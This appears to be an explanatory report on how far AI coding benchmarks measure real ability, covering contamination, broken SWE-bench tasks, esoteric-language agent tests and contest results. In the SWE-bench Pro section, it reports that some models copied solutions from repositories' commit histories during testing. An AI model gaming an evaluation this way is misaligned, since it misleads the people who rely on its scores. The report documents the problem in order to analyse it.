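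Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate for 76% of the 468 problems in a CodeForces benchmark, and easier problems were more likely to have one. They also found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of beginner-level Python tasks such as flattening a nested list. This is unsurprising, since programmers have written such functions many times.

The paper calls these figures lower bounds because the search covered only part of the data and the first judge missed some real duplicates. But false matches could inflate the CodeForces figure. If a judge had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each candidate, independently, a problem with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. In a check against human labels, Gemini 3 Flash accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, though the second judge presumably removed many of these errors.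 A more cautious figure is 28%, the share of CodeForces problems whose single most similar text was a duplicate.

Standard filters removed very few of the duplicates.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's match of 13-item sequences | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
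| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The search also showed that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data mistakenly contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers had reported a score. They have since fixed the error.

### Does training on duplicates teach a general skill?

To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and *fine-tuned* (further trained) Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half. They tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. If training taught a general skill, all three scores should rise. If only its scores on the two halves rose, the model had learned something specific to that benchmark, which they call *shallow generalization*. MuSR, in the table below, is a set of murder mysteries that a program generates from logical outlines.

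| Benchmark and training | Trained half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, most heavily altered duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
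| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The murder mysteries fit the idea of shallow generalization best. Training on half of them raised the score on the other half by over 20 points but barely changed the score on the related benchmark of detective stories. Training Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts most similar to the MuSR problems also barely changed its score.

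Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their related benchmarks were weak controls. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective stories, and guessing would score about 24%, so the model may have been unable to show any improvement. The control for the logic puzzles was a set of science questions, which require different knowledge. Flat scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that nothing carried over.

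Programming had the best-matched control, HumanEval, and its result contradicts the paper's title. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score by 11.7 points on HumanEval, but by only 7.2 points on the unseen half of MBPP. The duplicates included new solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 with a comment explaining each line, which may have taught Olmo 3 some general Python. The MBPP gain is uncertain, because each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

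The researchers then tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They had found that duplicates made up 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts for an MBPP problem, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. To match this rate, they trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 murder mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than versions trained on clean data. Part of Olmo 3's advantage came from the clean version getting worse during training. The researchers also based the rate on MBPP's beginner-level Python tasks, which are probably far more common in training data than unusual contest problems.

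Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are partly shallow because of soft contamination, "not that they are illusory." They also discuss the objection that developers may not need a model to generalize far if they can add every common task to its training data. That approach could work well for web forms and sorting routines, but it is less promising for rare problems, which may have no duplicates to train on. A high score on a benchmark whose problems have many duplicates in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve rare ones.

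### Why SWE-bench needed a second version

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, defines a correct answer less precisely than contest problems do. Its tasks are real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report or request, along with the code from before the fix, and must change the code. The change must pass the tests that came with the original fix, which the model never sees, without breaking tests that already passed.

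The original programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, which is not always the only correct one. One task from the library scikit-learn is based on a bug report that the code ignores a certain setting. The hidden test requires a warning with exact wording that the programmers agreed on in a later discussion, so a model could fix the problem sensibly and still fail.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and dropped the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw. From the rest, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators chose 500 for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set had somewhat more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original had understated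 what models could do. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because the tasks came from public code.

### What the 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first, then more slowly. The best score went from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

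They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imported a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description had left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other kinds of flaws.

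The 138 tasks are 27.6% of the benchmark, so the flawed share of all tasks is

0.276 × 0.594 ≈ 0.16

That is 82 of the 500 tasks. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then mean that the best model's failure rate on the other 418 tasks fell from about 10% to about 3%. Progress may have appeared to slow because the best models had few valid tasks left to solve.

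The 84% limit isn't firm, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors had considered almost impossible. If the model that scored 80.9% also passed 31 of the flawed tasks, it solved only about 89% of the sound ones and left about 45 unsolved. The slowdown could therefore be an artifact of the benchmark, but these figures don't prove that it was.

Leaked answers are one explanation for those 31 successes. In one task, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1, which the model could have learned from the release notes. In such a case, whether equally skilled models pass depends on whether they remember the project's history.

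To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's description, tests and original fix, and could change its questions over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the new code and line numbers for another fix from only the task's identifier. OpenAI published examples like these but not how often each model recalled answers, so the audit proves that leaks occurred but doesn't measure how much they raised scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

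### The replacement had flaws too

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro from longer tasks. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had found fewer leaks in it, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, describes two reviews of 286 tasks flagged by an automated filter. In one, AI agents read the code and ran the tests, and a researcher then judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate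 audit of the whole benchmark that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

Some of the tasks were too hard, as in SWE-bench Verified, because their tests were overly strict or their descriptions left out or misstated a requirement. Others were too easy because their tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1%.

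The best-scoring model must have passed some of the broken tasks. By the agents' count, 531 tasks were sound, or 72.6% of the benchmark, but the model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587. Even if it solved every sound task, it also passed at least 56 broken ones. Only about 30 of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, so at least 26 of the tasks it passed had other flaws, or at least 36 by the engineers' count. The model may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have remembered or found the original fix.

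The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after discovering that some models copied solutions from projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to their code. Removing the solutions from the training data wouldn't prevent this kind of leak, because the models find them during the test.

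### When a flaw looks like a trend

Broken tasks alone can't explain a rise from 23.3% to 80.3%, because the tasks didn't change during those eight months. A fixed set of flaws mainly shifts the level of the scores. It distorts a trend when scores approach the limit the flaws impose, or when newer models get better at passing flawed tasks. Extending the earlier formula shows both effects:

score = (1 − b)(q + c(1 − q)) + b·r

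Here b is the share of tasks with unfair tests, and r is the share of those tasks that the model passes anyway. Among the tasks with fair tests, q is the share the model can solve on its own, and c is the share whose answers it remembers. The invented examples below use b = 16%, as in SWE-bench Verified.

| Change between two models | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Ability stays at 60%; remembered answers rise from 0% to 50%, and passes on unfair tasks from 0% to 30% | 50% | 72% |
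| Ability rises from 90% to 97%; no leaks and no passes on unfair tasks | 76% | 81% |

In the first example, the score rises by over 20 points although the second model is no better at programming. In the second example, the score rises by only about six points although the second model fails 70% fewer of the sound tasks. Someone who looked only at the scores would see rapid progress in the first example and a ceiling in the second.

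Extra measurements can distinguish between these explanations. If leaks caused the rise, the newer model should lose most of its lead on problems published after both models' cutoffs. If unfair tests caused the apparent ceiling, scores should keep rising on a version of the benchmark without the broken tasks. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that anyone who publishes a ranking should also publish an audit with checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks.

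OpenAI's auditors recommend having experienced developers write new tasks specifically to test models. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) partly follows this approach. It scores solutions on design as well as correctness, using a method devised with help from open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. Because Cognition also made the tasks larger and the grading stricter, these drops don't measure how much familiar problems had raised the earlier scores.

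## Tests in programming languages the models have hardly seen

Another way to limit the effect of remembered answers is to keep a problem the same and change the programming language. A model's training data may include thousands of Python programs that sort a list, but very few in a rare language. If the model solves the problem in Python and fails in the rare language, the reason can't be that it hasn't learned the algorithm. Such tests measure performance in the long tail fairly directly, provided that the rare language isn't also harder to use.

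### How scores fall as a language gets rarer

Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Programming Language Distribution*, built BabelCode, a tool that converts a benchmark's tests from one language to another, and trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on 14 languages. Some models were trained on the languages in their natural proportions, and others on a more balanced mixture that repeated the rarer languages up to four times. Compared with the natural proportions, the balanced mixture raised pass@k by 66.48% in the seven rarer languages and lowered it by 12.94% in the seven common ones. The gain in rare languages didn't grow with model size, but the loss in common ones shrank to 2.47% for the largest models. Larger models can apparently improve in rare languages with little loss in common ones, but only if developers give the rare languages a larger share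 of the training data.

Many companies use private languages that no public model has seen. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) used Gleam and MoonBit as stand-ins for these. Both are general-purpose languages so new that models from 2024 and 2025 had seen almost no code in them. The researchers translated 227 hard problems into nine languages and gave each model one attempt at a time, with no tools.

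| Language | GitHub repositories, July 2025 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77.7% | 88.9% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59.3% | 86.4% |
| R | 981,000 | 55.0% | 80.1% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.4% | 69.1% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8% | 84.0% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52.4% | 73.2% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3% | 52.1% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

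Haskell has about 1/120 as many repositories as Java, yet o3-mini did almost as well in it. Scores drop sharply between Racket and Gleam. This pattern resembles the threshold in the long-tail model, where a network learns a skill only after training on enough examples of it. Leaked answers may widen the gap a little, as GPT-4o's date split suggested for Java, but they can't explain scores near zero.

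Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, which made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures, compared with under 10% in most of the better-known languages. On easier benchmarks the models solved up to 20% of the problems, often because the answer looks the same in many languages, such as a line that computes a cube's volume as `side * side * side`.

Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to teach the models the two languages. Relevant code examples or extracts from the documentation helped somewhat. Further pretraining on 28 million tokens of Gleam or 14 million of MoonBit helped most, raising scores on the hard problems to about 15%. Even the Gleam collection is less than a thousandth of the Python used for the 2021 Codex. Further pretraining can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers applied it to a base model and restored that ability by arithmetic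 on the parameters:

new model = base model after language training + (instruction-following model − original base model)

The result exceeded 25%, a large gain from little data but still well below the scores in Racket. However, the study didn't test an agent that could read the compiler's error messages and try again. Such an agent might have fixed many of the syntax errors.

*Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of code completion in the language Pharo, reviews several other findings of lasting gaps in how well models handle rare languages in real work. It also describes a method that translates Python code into rarer languages to produce training data. Two specialized models for high-performance computing that it covers outperformed much larger general ones, so targeted data can sometimes substitute for model size.

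### EsoLang-Bench and its low scores

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) tests models on five *esoteric* languages, designed as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a tape of memory cells and change them. In Befunge-98, execution travels in four directions over a grid of characters. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions. GitHub has between 340 and over 60,000 times as many repositories tagged for Python as for each of these languages. Sharma and Chopra argue that developers have no commercial reason to train models on them.

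The benchmark has 80 problems in four tiers of 20. An easy problem is to add two whole numbers, and an extra-hard one is to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The top models solved 100% of the problems in Python but 0% to 11.2% in the esoteric languages, where they solved none beyond the easy tier. The best score was nine problems out of 80, in Befunge-98, by a model that could revise its program up to five times after seeing the test results. No model solved any problem in Whitespace. Giving the models three solved examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

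Sharma and Chopra attributed the results to "fundamental limitations rather than incremental capability gaps." But it is hard to rule out that the tasks are also more difficult in these languages, as Brainfuck shows. A Brainfuck program reads input one character at a time, as code numbers. The digit 5 arrives as 53 and 7 as 55, so a program that simply adds them gets 108 and prints the letter l. A correct program must convert characters to numbers, handle numbers of several digits, carry between cells that hold at most 255, and convert the result back to characters. Python programmers rarely have to do this. The esoteric languages are therefore both less familiar and more work to use, whereas Gleam is mostly just less familiar.

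Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone can't explain such low scores, because models solve olympiad mathematics. They concede that proving scarcity is the cause would require an invented language whose frequency in training the experimenters control. They also report that one of them wrote solutions to most of the problems using only an interpreter, which runs the code, and the documentation given to the models. This shows that the documentation is enough for a person who can run and revise a program freely, which the models in the main tests could not do.

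### The same problems with an agent

In June 2026, a team that included some of the same researchers published a very different result. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the problems to six models working as agents.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
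| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 xhigh (GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting) was among the models that scored at most 11.2% on a revised version of EsoLang-Bench. The revision kept the problem statements and the requirement to pass all six tests, but changed almost everything else.

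| | EsoLang-Bench, main tests | June agent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda |
| Tools | None | File editing and a shell for running other programs |
| Form of answer | Code written directly in the esoteric language | Code written directly or produced by another program |
| Trial runs | None, or feedback on up to six versions | Unlimited runs on inputs the agent chose |
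| Feedback from official tests | In the set-ups with revisions, inputs, expected outputs and actual outputs | Pass or fail results only |
| Official submissions | One, or up to six versions with feedback | Up to three |
| Memory between problems | None | One session for all 80 problems, with saved files |
| Output limit | 32,000 tokens per answer | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Instructions | Full documentation with worked examples | Shorter reference card with common patterns and mistakes |
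| Run limit | 10 seconds, and 200,000 steps in Befunge-98 | 10 million steps |
| Sampling | Randomness set by the testers | Default settings of each agent program |
| Reported score | Average of three runs | First of three sessions |

Sharma and colleagues dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Even if GPT-5.4 had failed every Unlambda problem, it would have solved 319 of 400, or about 80%, so the omission can't explain the rise. The other sessions gave almost the same scores as the first. The official tests are public, and only isolated workspaces and instructions were meant to keep the agents from seeing them, but an agent that copied the test answers would still have to write a working Brainfuck program.

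The earlier score for GPT-5.4 is somewhat doubtful. The March version of EsoLang-Bench tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The revised version lists GPT-5.4 xhigh and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a different randomness setting, yet reports the same top score and the same results on two statistical tests. The contrast between low scores without an agent and high scores with one holds for this generation of models, but the exact gain for GPT-5.4 is less certain.

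Tools alone didn't produce the gain. EsoLang-Bench had already tested two agents with interpreter access, and they solved only 13.8% (OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.2) and 12.5% (Claude Code with Opus 4.5) of the Brainfuck problems. In June, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 had unlimited runs and still solved 5%. Sharma and colleagues also varied the number of runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited. More runs helped Opus 4.6 in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, helped Sonnet 4.6 only in Befunge-98, and hardly helped Haiku 4.5.

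The same six models score within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but differ by up to 88.4 points here. SWE-bench Verified consists of familiar work, so a flat score on a benchmark like it is poor evidence that progress on unfamiliar work has stopped.

### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing the esoteric language themselves. This technique is called *metaprogramming*, and nothing in their instructions suggested it.

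In the logs, Opus 4.6 makes this change in Brainfuck on the fourth problem, adding two whole numbers. It had written the first three programs by hand, but its handwritten program for addition, which was 1,884 bytes long, failed. It then wrote a Python library that tracked the position on the tape, reserved cells for each number, stored one decimal digit per cell, and had functions for copying, comparing and carrying. The library generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program that passed all six tests. Opus 4.6 reused the library on the next problem, multiplication, and on many later ones. When a test failed, it corrected the Python and generated the program again.

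Before starting the first Whitespace problem, Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line generator. This probably explains much of the rise from zero in Whitespace. Without tools, models kept adding visible characters, such as formatting marks and English introductions, and each one made the program invalid. A short script that prints only spaces, tabs and line breaks prevents this, and even Haiku 4.5 then solved 81.3% of the problems.

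To test how much the technique mattered, Sharma and colleagues required Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to write Brainfuck and Befunge-98 directly. Scores dropped sharply in both languages. In Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 of 80 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. But the researchers also removed shell access to enforce the rule, so part of the drop may come from the agents losing other useful scripts, such as ones for checking their work.

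No model solved more than nine problems in any esoteric language in EsoLang-Bench's main tests. Even without a generator, GPT-5.4 solved at least 20 more than that in Brainfuck. Working as an agent improved its direct use of the language, but metaprogramming and the shell accounted for most of the gain.

The generators didn't have to be written in Python. With JavaScript generators, Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust generators, they solved 55 and 79. Models have been trained on plenty of code in Python, JavaScript and Rust.

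### Written advice and working code

The weaker agents might have failed only because they hadn't thought of writing a generator. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them a written summary of the strategy, drawn mainly from Opus 4.6's work. Its instructions were to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, build reusable functions and test many kinds of input. In another condition, the agents also received a small code library that contained no solutions to the benchmark's problems.

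| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The numbers are problems solved out of 80. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the method once they had the parts, but could not build reliable parts from a description. The Brainfuck library supplied both a strategy and the hardest piece of the work, the decimal arithmetic on which earlier models had failed most often. The Befunge-98 library was only a simulator for checking programs, and the agents already had an interpreter, so it is unclear why the library helped GPT-5.4 mini so much. Haiku 4.5 gained almost nothing from either form of help.

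This suggests that, for a company with a private language, a tested library may help a mid-level model more than a longer manual would. One strong model or programmer could do the difficult part once, and cheaper models could reuse the result.

### Adaptation or a detour?

Sharma and colleagues interpret their result as adaptation to an unfamiliar language. A generator works only if its author understands exactly how the target language behaves, including what happens when a cell passes 255. The agents worked this out within a session from a short reference card and their own test runs. Human programmers also rely on generated code. Hardly anyone writes machine code by hand, because compilers generate it from languages that are easier to use.

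A skeptic can read the same behavior as evidence that the models remain weak in unfamiliar languages and have become good at avoiding them. The agents turned a Brainfuck problem into a Python problem, and their performance dropped by more than half when they couldn't. The idea of generating Brainfuck from another language may also have been in their training data, which the researchers could not inspect. Kambhampati's account of language models also still partly holds, since the agents relied on an external program, the interpreter, to check their proposals.

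Both descriptions fit the logs, but how widely the detour is available matters more for forecasting. It requires a target language with a small set of exact rules, a way to run code and a familiar language that can express the solution. Many new or private programming languages meet these conditions. Allowing generators only in another unfamiliar language could help distinguish between the two descriptions, but Sharma and colleagues tried only familiar languages.

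The result is clearer evidence against a hard ceiling. Opus 4.6 built decimal input in Brainfuck within a session, after one failed attempt, although Sharma and Chopra had written that "no amount of iteration or retrieval can synthesize it from first principles" when pretraining lacks the pattern. The model's weights did not change, and it stored what it had worked out in the Python library. This bears on Sutton's objection that models don't learn after release, because saved code was an effective substitute for learning in the weights across a sequence of 80 related problems. A new session without those files would have to start again.

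### What esoteric languages leave out

Sharma and colleagues chose esoteric languages as controlled substitutes for private languages, configuration formats and programming interfaces that rarely appear in public code. These languages share the unfamiliar syntax but lack much of what makes private code difficult. Brainfuck's rules fit on one page and don't change, while a bank's COBOL system may depend on thousands of files and the layout of its databases.

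The benchmark's problems are also short and precisely stated, such as sorting a list or finding a greatest common divisor, and the models had already learned how to solve them. Metaprogramming doesn't supply missing facts, such as a bank's unpublished rounding rule. An agent can sometimes find such facts in old code and records, but the benchmark's problems never required that kind of search.

Generated code can also be hard to maintain. The benchmark only required a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program to pass its tests. It didn't score readability or test whether a later change would break the program. A company's programmers have to read, review and change what an agent writes, although they could maintain the generator instead if it fits their system.

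Above all, every problem in the esoteric languages came with an interpreter, so the agent could safely run programs as often as needed. By contrast, testing a change to a payment system may require a copy of the database and several connected services. Even then, running the old code shows only how it currently rounds interest, which may not be how the bank wants the new version to round it.

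## Results on newly written contest problems

Unlike the esoteric-language tests, which put familiar problems into unfamiliar languages, programming contests pose new problems that contestants solve in ordinary languages such as C++. Organizers write the problems and keep them secret until the contest starts, so no model can have trained on the answers. A server then runs every submission against hidden tests. Good tests are hard to write. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) found that in older collections of contest problems, 30% or more of the programs that passed were wrong. Major contests have expert testers look for flaws in the tests beforehand. Hundreds or thousands of people also attempt the same problems under the same time limit, which gives a human ranking to compare a system with.

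### Algorithm contests and heuristic contests

In an algorithm contest, a program must find a correct answer to each problem within a few seconds, which usually rules out trying every possibility. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours and get credit for a problem only if their program passes all the tests. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, gives partial credit by dividing each 100-point problem into subtasks, such as the same problem with smaller inputs.

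A heuristic contest sets a single problem whose best answer nobody can compute, and ranks programs by how good their answers are. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* gives the example of choosing 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and planning a short route for them. There are about 10^200 possibilities, so contestants write programs that keep improving a route until time runs out, then spend hours or weeks refining those programs.

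### A million programs, ten submissions

Li and colleagues built AlphaCode at DeepMind for algorithm contests. They trained it on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on past contest problems. For each new problem, it generated up to a million programs and ran them on the examples in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them. A second model generated more test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on these. It then submitted one program from each group, up to ten in total, starting with the largest group. A large group was more likely to be right because correct programs give the same outputs, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways.

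In simulated entries to ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. Li and colleagues also measured how its best version's performance on held-out problems improved with more samples.

| Programs generated per problem | Problems solved with ten submissions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% |

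Each tenfold increase in the number of samples raised AlphaCode's solve rate by roughly the same amount, 4.4 percentage points on average. At that rate, solving every problem would take about 10^21 programs per problem, so in practice sampling alone would leave AlphaCode far short of a perfect score. But larger models gained more from each tenfold increase, and Li and colleagues concluded that a better model could reach the same solve rate with exponentially fewer samples.

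### From a hand-built strategy to a trained one

OpenAI entered the 2024 IOI with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes its hand-built strategy, which was much like AlphaCode's. The system generated 10,000 programs for each subtask, grouped them by their outputs on 256 generated inputs, and ranked the groups by a formula OpenAI tuned on earlier olympiads. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as human contestants.

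The system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored about 156. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold. The model had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection strategy failed to select them within the original limit.

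OpenAI then tested o3, which was trained with much more reinforcement learning, on the same six problems. OpenAI sampled about 1,000 programs per problem from o3, without splitting the problems into subtasks, and submitted the 50 that had used the most inference compute. o3 scored 395.64. In its reasoning, it often checked a fast program by writing a simpler, slower one and comparing their answers. Nobody had programmed o3 to do this check, which does some of what o1-ioi's hand-built strategy did.

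Ratings on Codeforces, where a higher number means a stronger contestant, show the same progression.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 |
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, without a selection strategy | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2,214 |
| o3, early version | 2,724 |

The result shows that o3 could do without a strategy that had added about 400 points to a weaker model. This was not a controlled comparison of the two strategies, because o3 was stronger and had newer training data.

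### Why the hard tier scored zero

In June 2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, written by a team that included olympiad medalists, reached a much less favorable conclusion. The team collected 584 problems, capturing each one before solutions appeared online, and sorted them by Codeforces difficulty rating. A contestant has an even chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. Problems rated up to 2,000 counted as easy, those up to 3,000 as medium and the rest as hard. With one attempt at each problem and no tools, the best model, o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones, but neither it nor any other model solved a hard one.

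The medalists also labeled problems by the kind of thinking they required. Models did well where they could combine standard techniques or follow a long derivation, and badly where a solution depended on one unexpected observation or on handling many special cases. The team compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm but 25 fewer in implementing it. The team attributed high scores to "implementation precision and tool augmentation, not superior reasoning." This explanation is close to Kambhampati's account of language models as approximate retrieval.

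The zero looks less like a separate barrier when set against the model's overall rating of 2,116. In the standard Elo system, a contestant rated r solves a problem rated d with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

A person rated 2,116 would therefore solve a problem rated 3,000 about 0.6% of the time. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2,719 for o4-mini with tools and several attempts, which would raise the chance to 17%. In the team's tests, increasing only the number of attempts, to ten, raised the rating of o4-mini-medium, the same model with less reasoning, from 1,793 to 2,334, but the model still solved no hard problems.

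The lack of tools may also have exaggerated the models' weakness in observation. In one of the team's examples, two players play a game of repainting a row of red and blue cells. A contestant can solve it by writing a short program to analyze small rows and noticing that the results eventually repeat every 34 cells. The models in the main test could not run such a program, so they would have had to do the calculation in text.

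### The finals of 2025

At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, which no human team did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), GPT-5 solved 11 of them, and an experimental model solved the hardest after nine submissions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold medal level. At the IOI earlier that year, an OpenAI system outscored all but five of the 330 human contestants.

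The companies disclosed little about how these systems worked, but researchers at NVIDIA soon published a method that others could check. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. Like AlphaCode, their system generated many programs, grouped them by behavior and chose which to submit.

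### The AtCoder World Tour Finals

The Japanese contest site AtCoder holds annual finals with separate heuristic and algorithm divisions, each for about a dozen of the world's best contestants. In 2025 OpenAI entered a model in only the heuristic division, and it finished second. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model ran for ten hours without human help. It led for most of the contest before Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, overtook it. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division.

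In July 2026, OpenAI's system won both divisions. The organizers had chosen a heuristic problem that they expected to favor people, but the system won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match its score.

The algorithm division lasted seven hours and had five problems, labeled A to E. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. No finalist solved C or E. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. After two hours, the system had tried both several times without success. It solved D after about three hours and E later.

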